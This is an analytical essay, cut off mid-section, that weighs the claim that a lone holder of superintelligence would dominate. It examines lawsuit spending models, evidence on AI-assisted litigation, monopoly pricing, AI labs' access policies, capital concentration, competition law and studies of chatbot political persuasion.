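Marc Galanter's 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* divides litigants into one-shotters, such as a person injured in a car crash, and repeat players, such as the insurance company on the other side. Repeat players know the procedure, have specialists on hand, get to know court staff and can risk losing some cases. They can also "play for rules" by settling cases likely to set a bad precedent for them and fighting those likely to set a good one. The injured person has only one case and little reason to care about precedent.

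Katz's model supports part of this. A party that cares about future cases has more at stake in the present one. A higher stake has the same effect as cheaper legal work, so that party spends more and is more likely to win. The historical evidence is weaker. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues examined a century of decisions by American state supreme courts and found that stronger parties did better, but only by a small margin. Khan, in *‘To Have and Have Not’*, linked early civil court records to data on litigants' wealth. Repeat players tended to be richer, but wealth made no difference to who won. The type of case mattered more. Khan concluded that those courts served mainly as an effective way to enforce debts. Simple debt cases usually give even a skilled lawyer little to argue about.

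*In Litigation* (Zhou, 2007) modelled lawsuits in which one side's costs are higher and found that a moderate difference may improve access to justice. The imbalance in Zuckerberg's scenario is far from moderate, and it would enlarge the advantage that Galanter described. A superintelligent lawyer working for an insurer could plan ten thousand lawsuits as a single campaign and choose which ones to lose. The benefit would grow with the number of cases, so the only holder of superintelligence would be much more dangerous as a company with many lawsuits than as an individual with one.

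### Whether the more persuasive argument is the better one

The argument so far assumes that a lawyer's skill at winning is different from being right, and *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that. Volokh, an American law professor, proposes a competition to test whether an AI is fit to be a judge. The AI and perhaps ten human judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts rates the opinions without knowing which are the AI's. The AI passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as well as the average human's. Volokh uses persuasion as the test because experts who are persuaded by the argument for a result have concluded that the result is correct.

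If the superintelligent lawyer persuades every competent judge that its client should win, it is hard to say by what standard the client was wrong on the merits. That would remove much of the objection to only one side having such a lawyer. The lawyer would surely win some good cases that an ordinary lawyer would have lost by missing the best argument.

But Volokh's AI judge constructs persuasive arguments for each possible result and then picks the most persuasive one. In Zuckerberg's courtroom, the judge hears a superintelligent argument for one side and an ordinary argument for the other, so the superintelligent argument could win even if the best reply would have defeated it.

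Volokh also limits the test to questions of law and of how law applies to facts, and treats finding the facts as a different matter. Whether a driver ran a red light has a correct answer, and a jury is mistaken if a brilliant lawyer convinces it of the wrong one. Zuckerberg's fear is therefore most clearly justified in disputes about facts, particularly those that depend on testimony.

Volokh's main practical worry about AI judges is that somebody might hack them or exploit unexpected glitches in their reasoning. Human judges have weaknesses too, such as getting tired, trusting confident speakers and giving too much weight to whatever they heard first. A lawyer that knew these weaknesses well enough could persuade a judge of almost anything, and the judge's agreement would be poor evidence that the lawyer's side deserved to win.

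### Beyond the human range

Every study described here compares having a human lawyer with having a different human lawyer, limited help or no help. The largest multiplier they suggest is about 4, from the eviction cases in the Massachusetts district court. Zuckerberg's example may involve multipliers of 100 or more, and at that size the formulas are only guesses. Under Hirshleifer and Osborne's formula, such a lawyer wins nearly all weak cases and more than half of the almost hopeless ones. Under Osório and Luppi's formula, the soundness of the case still limits the lawyer's chance of winning.

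The judge's understanding might also limit this advantage. An argument too subtle for a judge to follow won't persuade her, so beyond some point extra intelligence might add little in the courtroom, though it could still help a great deal with discovery and contracts. But a superintelligent lawyer would also be better at explaining things simply, and could test thousands of versions of an argument on a model of that judge before filing one. A judge who knew that only one side had such a lawyer might respond by appointing an expert to help the other side, or by refusing to rule on any argument she could not check herself.

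## Lawsuits in which both sides have AI lawyers

Zuckerberg expects courts to become fairer and more efficient if everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. The contest formula supports the claim about fairness, because when both sides have equally good lawyers, each side's chance of winning equals m, the chance its case deserves.

The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky makes the same argument with an example in *Automating oral argument*. Without AI, one lawyer might perform at 7 out of 10 and the other at 4, and with AI both might perform at 8. If those scores measure skill and r is 1, the better lawyer has a 64% chance of winning an otherwise even case without AI and a 50% chance with it. For AI to equalize the two sides, they would need the same model and equal computing power, and the judge would have to be able to follow their arguments.

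The formula is much less kind to the claim about efficiency, at least if efficiency means cheaper lawsuits.

### Why cheaper legal work may not make lawsuits cheaper

As in the one-sided case, each side keeps spending until another dollar of work would bring in only a dollar. Suppose the prize is V, a unit of legal effort costs c, and the plaintiff buys x units. Extra effort raises the plaintiff's chance of winning, p, at the rate r × p(1 − p)/x, so the plaintiff stops when

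cx = r × p(1 − p) × V

The left side is the plaintiff's whole legal bill. The defendant, who loses V if the plaintiff wins, faces the same condition and ends up with the same bill. Equal bills at equal prices buy equal effort, so p equals m, and each side spends

r × m(1 − m) × V

The price c does not affect how much each side spends. With V = $100,000, m = 0.5 and r = 1, each side spends $25,000, which buys 100 hours of work at $250 an hour, and together they spend half the prize on lawyers. If AI halves the price to $125, each side buys 200 hours, still spends $25,000 and still wins half the time. Neither side can safely stop at 100 hours, because the other would gain by buying more.

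Making the two sides' lawyers equally good can even increase spending. If one side's lawyer is four times as good, that side has an 80% chance of winning an otherwise balanced case, and each side spends only $16,000 because more effort would change little. Giving the weaker side an equal lawyer makes the case close again and raises spending back to $25,000 each.

### Where the model fails

The derivation assumes that the case is already in court and will go to judgment. It also assumes that both sides know m and V, that each pays its own costs, and that every dollar buys work that might persuade the judge.

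Halving the price of legal work saves money on tasks that don't help persuade the court, such as filing, formatting and scheduling. If every case also needs 40 hours of these tasks from each side, halving the $250 hourly price saves each side $5,000. Limits on argument save money too. If page limits held each side to 50 hours of useful work, halving the price would cut its bill from $12,500 to $6,250. Deffains, Demougin and Desrieux (2016), in *Choosing ADR or Litigation*, found something similar in a contest model, where going to court can be more efficient than alternatives such as arbitration even though court rules make effective argument more expensive. Fixed fees can also help, because a lawyer who charges one has little reason to do twice as much work when it becomes cheaper, and competition could then bring the fee down.

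*Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game* (Farmer and Pecorino, 1999) also models the choice of whether to fight at all. If r were 1.5, a plaintiff with a 20% chance of winning $100,000 would expect to win $20,000 but spend $24,000, and so would not sue.

For small claims, the main obstacle is the cost of getting started. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models a person who can hire a lawyer, handle the case alone or give up. Suppose a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins 60% of the time, while going alone wins 30% of the time and takes drafting effort that the person values at $2,400. Going alone is then the best choice for claims worth between $8,000 and $12,000. If AI halves the drafting effort, the range widens to between $4,000 and $16,000. People with claims between $12,000 and $16,000 would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and those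 with claims between $4,000 and $8,000 would have given up. The second group's cases add to the total cost of litigation, but the added cost is worthwhile if their claims are good.

Settlement further complicates the forecast. In the $100,000 example, the plaintiff should accept anything above $25,000 and the defendant should pay up to $75,000, whatever the price of legal work. But where AI does make trials cheaper, both sides save less by settling. AI Frontiers' *Hyperlaw* calls this the litigation effect and contrasts it with a contracting effect, in which cheaper drafting leads to more complete contracts and so fewer disputes. Strangers in a car crash have no contract with each other, so *AI and the law* (2024) predicts faster legal change in accident and injury law.

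Two good AI lawyers might also agree about what a case is worth, which would make settlement easier. Current chatbots sometimes make it harder. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes a plaintiff who slipped in a store and demanded $700,000, apparently on ChatGPT's advice. The judge, Allison Goddard, had to explain why the claim was worth far less.

### Three bottlenecks

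In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make an argument that closely parallels the spending result. They distinguish legal outputs, such as briefs and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as winning a case. AI makes outputs cheaper, but they argue that three bottlenecks will keep outcomes expensive unless the law changes.

Rules on who may practise law could limit who gets an AI lawyer. In most American debt-collection suits, the defendant loses by default for not responding, although many of the suits have no merit and responding is fairly simple. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in New York's response form. A federal judge protected the scheme from the practice rules in 2022, but an appeals court threw out that protection in September 2025. An AI tool that gave the same help could face the same restrictions.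 States are moving in different directions. In Arizona, the number of businesses operating under looser ownership rules rose from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025, while in Utah, which tightened its entry requirements, it fell from 39 to 11.

The rules have done less to stop people from asking a general-purpose chatbot for legal help. Kim reports that the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman reopen a settled lawsuit. The case is now in court, and OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT is not a person and does not practise law.

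The second bottleneck is the adversarial dynamic in the spending formula, and the main historical evidence for it comes from discovery. Search software made documents easier to review, but there were also far more of them, and lawyers ran up each other's costs through excessive requests and disclosure. In cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, large American companies' average litigation costs rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Merger agreements also grew, from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016.

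These figures are suggestive at best. Costs would also have risen if companies had been fighting over larger sums, and nobody knows what discovery would have cost without the software. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence doesn't establish causation. They cite the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav, who thinks the data on discovery abuse are too limited to be confident either way, and John Coates, who argues that merger agreements grew longer for a good reason, which was to address new legal risks.

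Human involvement is the last bottleneck, and it would remain even if legal work cost nothing, because someone has to understand a contract before signing it and a judge has to decide each case. Debt collectors have already flooded American courts with cheap lawsuits, and some courts responded by leaving cases to assistants or running courtrooms without a judge. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that wanting to keep humans in charge is a value judgement, and someone who was happy to let an AI decide small claims would consider this bottleneck optional.

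### How well AI does legal work

Unikowsky tested AI advocacy in July 2025 on a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court, Williams v. Reed. He gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents, then had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He concluded that an AI would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate, and said Claude made several clever arguments he had not thought of. Claude also misunderstood a few questions. The test favored Claude in some ways. Unikowsky tidied the transcript, left out questions that no longer made sense after Claude's answers, and judged the result himself. The justices could not follow up on a weak answer.

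Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, repeated the exercise with a newer model and the appeals court case TikTok v. Garland. On one question, the model's first answer contained arguments that the government's lawyer had made only after a judge pressed him. But when they asked a question that misdescribed a precedent, the model accepted the false description and reasoned from it. An opponent with an equally good AI would probably catch such an error.

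Two controlled trials that Curl and colleagues cite offer some evidence on whether AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker lawyers. Jonathan Choi and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with AI worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly, with the weakest students gaining most. In a later trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, newer tools increased speed and improved quality more clearly, though one of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, also introduced some invented material. If weaker lawyers generally gain more, universal access to AI would make lawsuits fairer even before anyone has a superintelligent lawyer. Both trials tested students, using models that are now far out of date.

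In newer benchmark results, the best score on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, rose from about 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that makes some of these benchmarks. Models do worse on long assignments. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, the best model met every requirement in about 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October. Missing even one requirement can matter in a lawsuit, since it could be a filing deadline. In a separate run of the same benchmark, a good model met about 83% of the individual requirements. The two results are compatible, because a model that met each of ten independent requirements 83% of the time would meet all ten only 16% of the time.

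### People who represent themselves with AI

The closest thing to a real-world trial of Zuckerberg's proposal is how Americans without lawyers have acted since chatbots became available. For two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners had a party without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share reached 16.8%, or 41,490 cases, in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), which looked only at plaintiffs, found that 22.3% had no lawyer in the last quarter of that year.

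AI is probably a large part of the reason more people are representing themselves. In a sample of complaints that included some filed by lawyers, the share that a detector flagged as containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues used prisoners' cases as a comparison group and found that self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in other cases, or 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. None of these studies had data on who used a chatbot, so other causes may have contributed.

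People without lawyers are getting into court more easily, but they are not clearly doing better once there. Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy found little change since then in how such cases end. Among those resolved within six months, judges dismissed about 60% before the AI period and 63% during it, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

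Complaints with signs of AI drafting did somewhat worse than others. Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that plaintiffs had written freely rather than on a court form:

| | Signs of AI drafting | No such signs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Filer new to the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

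Only 47 of the AI-flagged cases had a clear judgment, so the difference in wins could easily be due to chance. The higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI hurt anyone's case. The method detects complaints that read like a chatbot's prose, so it probably misses people who used AI carefully and rewrote the result. Easier drafting may also attract weaker claims, so AI could be helping some people even if the overall success rate stays steady. More people are also getting something from their lawsuits, since settlements within six months of filing rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900.

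Errors are common enough to burden everyone. Ho and Martin mention a database of more than 1,800 court decisions worldwide that discuss alleged or proven AI fabrications, submitted by lawyers and by people without lawyers. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. People who rely on chatbots may also lack the confidentiality that a lawyer's client has. On the same day in February 2026, a court in Michigan shielded one litigant's ChatGPT conversations from the other side, while a court in New York refused to shield documents a defendant had created with Claude.

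The data on cost fit the spending formula fairly well. By the second quarter of 2025, docket entries (filings, orders and the like) in the first six months of a case had risen 38% where a party had no lawyer and 23% where both sides had lawyers. Household spending on legal services did not fall, and Zhang and colleagues report that the 100 largest American law firms took in 13% more revenue in 2025, although billable hours at a sample of them barely rose. Household spending had already jumped in 2021, before chatbots, so AI does not explain all of this. Still, there is no sign yet that cheaper legal work has made litigation cheaper overall.

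Many of these plaintiffs face a professional lawyer who also has AI, which is different from the world Zuckerberg describes. Their cases are a test of cheap access to a fairly good AI. So far, that access has helped people get into court more than it has put them on an equal footing with their opponents.

### The judge has to keep up

Zuckerberg's example covers two litigants and their lawyers but not the judge's limited time. If AI doubles the number of cases and each side files twice as many pages, the same judge has a quarter of the time for each page. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that litigation will grow two- to fivefold. Only Congress can add federal judges, and it last did so on a large scale in 1990. Arbel calculated that moving all the money for civil legal aid to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%.

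The federal courts have coped so far, and cases take no longer than before. Some judges welcome the change. Maritza Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she can usually tell what a litigant is arguing in an AI-drafted motion, so she gets through it faster than one the litigant wrote without AI.

Equally good AI lawyers may not produce a fair result if they are much more capable than the judge. They can expose each other's errors, so the judge may only need to check the points on which they disagree. But if the judge can't understand those points, or there are too many to check, decisions become more random, which helps the side with the weaker case.

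Advocates are adopting AI faster than judges. In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges described by Ho and Martin, more than 60% had used an AI tool at work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily, and about 20% banned AI in their chambers. Judges also preferred the AI features of familiar legal databases to general-purpose models, though those features can be much weaker. When asked to list all federal crimes, Westlaw's tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and made up 121.

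Supreme Court advocates may be able to use AI in ways the justices can't match. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* describes how the advocate Neal Katyal prepared for a case about tariffs with an AI whose training data, he said, included every question the justices had asked in 25 years. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has said she does not use generative AI because it would be insecure. Even if she did, she would have far less training data on the advocates, most of whom argue only five to twenty Supreme Court cases in a career.

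If judges had equally good tools, they could check each side's claims and look for arguments both had missed. Ho and Martin give an example of how this might work. In 2010, Justice Stephen Breyer attached to a dissent a 43-page list of federal officials whose legal protection from dismissal was similar to the kind the court had just struck down. A Stanford research system recovered 93% of his list in under an hour and found at least eight more plausible entries. One of these involved a law the court struck down about a decade later.

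Better tools for judges would also save money in a way that better tools for lawyers do not. When a judge can work out the answer independently, the result depends less on the lawyers, so r falls. If r fell from 1 to 0.5, each side in the $100,000 case would spend $12,500 instead of $25,000. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) proposes roughly this remedy: giving courts AI tools to handle extra cases instead of cutting back people's rights, as courts have done in the past.

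Even if every litigant had an equally good AI lawyer, a company that supplied the judges' AI could influence how they read the law in every case, through training choices that nobody outside the company can see. If the company were itself a party to a case, it might also be able to read the judge's questions to the model. As a safeguard, Ho and Martin suggest that the courts run their own system, with models from several developers and contracts that forbid the developers to keep what judges type.

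## A market in which one firm has superintelligence

A lawsuit usually has one winner, but several firms can survive in a market even when one is much better than the rest. Zuckerberg's claim that a lone business with superintelligence would outcompete all others therefore needs more support than his claim about the lone lawyer. He also predicts that the market would be less dynamic and less broadly prosperous than today's. Even if the firm won every sale, that prediction could be wrong.

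A firm with superintelligence could produce more cheaply, invent faster, bargain better, trade on better forecasts or start competing with its own customers. The effect of lower costs is the easiest to work out.

### How much cheaper the firm has to be

Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what a cost-cutting invention is worth in competitive and monopolised industries. Economists call such an invention drastic if the old technology no longer limits the price the invention's owner can charge, and non-drastic if it still does.

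Suppose buyers take Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q dollars, and every firm spends $60 to make a unit. Competition keeps the price at $60, so the firms sell 40 units in total and make no profit. Then one firm uses AI to cut its unit cost to c dollars. If it had no rivals, the firm would make the most profit by charging (100 + c)/2 dollars.

If c is $40, that formula gives a price of $70, but the rivals would undercut any price above $60. The firm therefore charges just under $60, makes all 40 sales and earns about $800. The rivals sell nothing, but they still protect buyers because they would return if the price rose. If c is $20 or less, the innovation is drastic, meaning that the firm's monopoly price is no higher than the rivals' cost. The firm can then charge that price without the rivals returning.

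In the table, buyers' surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they do pay.

| Lone firm's unit cost | Price | Units sold | Firm's profit | Buyers' surplus | Buyers' surplus if every firm had that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (no AI) | $60 | 40 | $0 | $800 | $800 |
| $40 | $60 | 40 | $800 | $800 | $1,800 |
| $20 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $800 | $3,200 |
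| $10 | $55 | 45 | $2,025 | $1,013 | $4,050 |
| $0 | $50 | 50 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $5,000 |

On these assumptions, Zuckerberg is right that the firm would take the whole market. Buyers would never be worse off than before, but they would gain nothing unless the AI cut costs by more than two-thirds, and even then the firm would keep most of the benefit. If every firm had the AI, competition would force them to pass the whole saving on to buyers.

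A superintelligent firm might also charge different buyers different prices. Suppose its cost is zero, it can work out what each buyer would pay, and buyers cannot resell. It would charge $60 to everyone who values the product at $60 or more, because rivals would sell to them at that price, and charge everyone else what the product is worth to them. Its profit would rise from $2,500 to $4,200, and buyers' surplus would fall back to $800, wiping out all they had gained from the lower cost.

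Arrow's main result supports the prediction about dynamism. A monopolist with a unit cost of $60 and no fear of entry charges $80 and earns $400. Cutting its unit cost to $40 raises its profit to $900, a gain of $500. An inventor in the competitive industry gains $800 from the same improvement. The monopolist gains less because part of its new profit replaces profit it already had. If the invention cost $600 to develop, only the competitive industry would produce it.

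But superintelligence would also make inventing cheaper. If it cut the development cost to $60, the monopolist would go ahead too. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, note that a monopolist has an extra reason to invent something if it expects a rival to do so otherwise. They also found that a secure monopolist sometimes has more incentive than a competitor to add a cheaper, lower-quality product, although consumers were worse off under monopoly in every case they analysed.

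### Bargaining and trading

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested on a small scale whether better AI gets better prices. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees had AI agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. In two of the four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

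The people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger agent did, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's deals. Customers who don't know they are losing have no reason to look for a better agent, so competition may be slow to correct this advantage. The advantage is also mostly relative, since the seller's extra $2.68 comes from the buyer. However, these were colleagues trading second-hand goods with no standard price, and a shopper who can compare ten sellers doesn't need to negotiate better than any of them.

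Better forecasts are worth most when nobody else has them. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually*, a LessWrong forum essay by a former quantitative trader, gives the example of a 1% price gap between two bitcoin exchanges, on $100 million of trade a year. A trader who exploits the gap alone makes $1 million. If a second trader joins, the gap might shrink to 0.5%, and the two would share $500,000.

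The essay puts the trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year, and a lone superintelligence could probably take a large part of it. But once other traders realised that it bought only what was about to rise, they would offer worse prices or stop trading with it.

### Factories, licences and trust

The worked example assumes that all firms sell identical goods, that one firm can supply everyone at once, and that AI can cut costs without limit. Rivals can survive if any of these assumptions is false.

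Suppose the firm with the $40 cost can make only 15 units. Its rivals supply the other 25, the price stays at $60, and the firm earns $300 instead of $800. Even if its cost fell to zero, it could not push the price below $60 unless it could make more than 40 units.

Intelligence is also only part of the cost of most products. If $45 of the $60 pays for materials, energy and machinery, free intelligence cuts the cost only to $45, which is not drastic. The firm would earn $600, and the owner of a scarce factory or licence it needed could demand much of that. A superintelligence might invent a process that needs less energy or a simpler factory, but somebody would still have to build the factory.

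The same limit applies to invention. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Anthropic's scientists used an unrestricted model to speed up protein design about tenfold. If design takes one year of a ten-year drug project, and trials and approval take the other nine, designing ten times faster saves about 11 months.

Older goods can keep selling when they differ from newer ones. Moresi and Schwartz give the example of disposable cameras, which sell alongside regular ones. Similarly, many patients would stay with a doctor they trusted even if a better one were available.

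Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues in his essay that people will keep their jobs because computing power will always be finite, so it will make sense to use AI where it is most valuable. The same constraint would limit a firm that alone had superintelligence. If an hour of its AI's time earned $1,000 designing chips and $10 managing bakeries, the firm would leave the bakeries to the bakers, even if its AI could run them better. The claim that such a firm would outcompete all others is most plausible in software, finance and design, where intelligence is the main input and the firm can expand without building much.

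### Whether to sell the best AI or keep it

The unfair-advantage argument assumes that the holder would keep superintelligence for its own use, but a company might make more money by selling access. In Arrow's model, the inventor of the $40 process can license it to every rival for $20 a unit. The inventor then earns the same $800 without owning a factory. The rivals survive, but buyers still pay $60, so wide access does not guarantee that the benefits spread.

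AI developers have a further reason to sell access to their models. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little, so any sale priced above the cost of inference compute helps pay for the training. A developer that held its model back would also lose customers to rivals with similar models.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that whether a laboratory should sell access to its models depends on the size of its lead. A laboratory far ahead of everyone should sell its models at a high markup, and a laboratory tied with several others should sell products built on its models. A laboratory with a narrow lead might do best to keep its strongest model to itself and build products that competitors can't match, although this would probably destroy its revenue from selling model access. By this reasoning, Zuckerberg's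 lone firm has the most to gain from selling its models.

Trading is an exception, because selling the model would destroy much of its value. The LessWrong essay estimates that a leading laboratory could set up a trading business within a year and make at least $1 billion from it. Readers objected that shopping-centre owners rent out units instead of running the shops, and that rivals would soon have equally good models. The author agreed that specialists would run most businesses better, but disagreed about trading.

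A firm also has a strategic reason to keep its best model to itself. Parker Whitfill, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a competitor that bought the model could use it to build the next one without having paid for the original research. A commenter expects laboratories to avoid this by using their best models internally and releasing narrow models or much weaker general ones.

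A company has the most reason to keep its AI to itself when the AI's value depends on others not having it. Scheduling software is worth as much to a hospital when other hospitals have it too, so the developer can sell it to all of them. But a forecast of tomorrow's share prices is worth far less once everyone has it.

### What the leading laboratories do

In 2026 the leading laboratories mostly sell access to their models. CTV News reported that OpenAI had passed one billion active users and two million business customers, and in September the company said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea of hoarding the best models and called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing".

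The laboratories restrict access to some abilities. In June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, and gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. According to eWeek, about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries belonged to the restricted programme that month. Anthropic kept the two-tier system for the successors it released in November. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gives only vetted researchers, government bodies and companies unrestricted access to its cyber models. The stated reason is safety, but the chosen organisations and the developers themselves still have exclusive access.

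Developers also try to stop customers from using their models to build competitors. TechSpot reports that Fable 5 includes monitoring for distillation, and Reuters reported in November that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of distillation to build rival models. Even some open-weight models come with conditions. Tunguz's *The Great Segmentation* describes a licence from the Chinese developer Z.ai that requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before using Z.ai's flagship model commercially.

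A supplier can do more damage by moving into its customers' business, because it can see what they buy and can stop serving them. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding assistant built on Claude, while Windsurf was negotiating a sale to OpenAI. *AI Value Chain*, a post on the AI company Shisa.AI's blog, notes that Anthropic was promoting its own coding product to the same customers at the time. Tunguz reports that OpenAI gave the maker of Cursor, a similar product, notice that its access would end on 12 November 2026, after SpaceX bought the company. OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract.

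Cursor could easily do without OpenAI's models, which handled only about 5% of its traffic, and Anthropic increased its supply of Claude the same day. A business that depended on the only superintelligence would have no other supplier, and the mere threat of losing access might make it accept a higher price or stay out of the supplier's markets.

### Whether AI favours the largest pools of capital

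Some economists expect AI to concentrate wealth even if no single party owns it. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that inequality from accumulating capital used to correct itself. More machines made workers more valuable, which raised wages and lowered the return on the next machine. If AI and robots could replace workers entirely, this correction would disappear.

Large investors also tend to earn higher returns than small ones, partly because they can buy into private companies during their fastest growth. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. If a large fortune earns 7% a year and a small one 5%, and both owners reinvest everything, the ratio between the fortunes doubles about every 37 years.

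Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, give a different reason why economic power could concentrate. Once everyone's AI can extract the useful ideas from public information, a firm is limited by the money it has to act on them. Investors would then do best by pooling their capital under a few decision-makers, and in the extreme case nearly all of it would end up with one. Vincent and colleagues call this possible extreme a "capital singularity" and do not estimate how likely it is.

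In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise to perhaps 70%, but doubts that it would approach 100%. To get there, returns on capital would have to stay high enough to attract savings no matter how much capital already existed, and shortages of land or energy would probably lower those returns. Rapid progress also makes last year's AI equipment obsolete, so its owners must earn more just to break even.

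Those are good objections to the claim that workers' share of income will fall to zero. They are weaker against the claim that large investors will outgrow small ones, because that claim depends on the gap between their returns. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could narrow that gap by making private companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but they doubt it would close.

### How concentrated the markets are

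Concentration varies a lot between building AI models, selling chatbots and renting out computing power. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had six times as many web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. It also said that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, which would be 80% of the total. In the same sentence, OpenAI gave the same ratio for the next largest app alone, and both figures can be exact only if there is just one other app. ChatGPT's lead may have shrunk since then, as Alphabet announced in October that Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users.

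Regulators often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. American merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. One firm with an 80% share adds 6,400 on its own, although time spent on an app is only a rough guide to market share. Big Technology counts perhaps five to seven laboratories at or near the frontier, and six with equal shares would give an index of 1,667.

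In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority estimated that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. Those two shares alone add at least 1,800 points to the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared market shares. This concentration may matter more than ChatGPT's lead among chatbots, because a laboratory that loses its computing power may take years to replace it, while a dissatisfied user can switch chatbots in a minute.

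### What competition law can reach

American competition law would not prohibit what the firm in the worked example does. Its price of just under $60 is well above its own cost of $40, so this is not predatory pricing, and winning a monopoly with a better or cheaper product is legal. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the US Supreme Court said that charging monopoly prices is not in itself unlawful, and that the prospect of doing so encourages firms to innovate. The court was also reluctant to make monopolists share what they have built, which is the remedy a business denied access to the only superintelligence would want. European Union law goes further by forbidding dominant firms from charging unfair prices and, in exceptional cases, from refusing to supply rivals with something indispensable.

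American and European courts can stop a firm from protecting its position through practices such as exclusive contracts, price-fixing or buying up competitors. In United States v. Google, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly through deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini app, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

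The government had filed that case in October 2020, almost five years earlier. Delay can also help the defendant. In November 2025 another federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected the government's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly in social networking. The government had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling, and by then Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube. A firm with superintelligence could transform several markets before a court ruled on the first.

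Competition law can obstruct people who try to bargain with a dominant AI company. If thousands of journalists or researchers jointly set terms for using their work in training, a court might treat them as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to declare such joint bargaining legal.

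## Elections, lobbying and the hold on government

A firm that dominates a market still has to obey competition law, but a party that wins enough political contests can rewrite that law. Zuckerberg warns of totalitarian government without explaining how better AI would help anyone win an election or hold on to a state. Researchers have run large experiments on whether AI can change individual voters' opinions, but there are only arguments about whether it could help someone take or keep control of the government.

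### How well chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

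Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added 1.6 points. Later training had a larger effect, with two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differing by 3.5 points.

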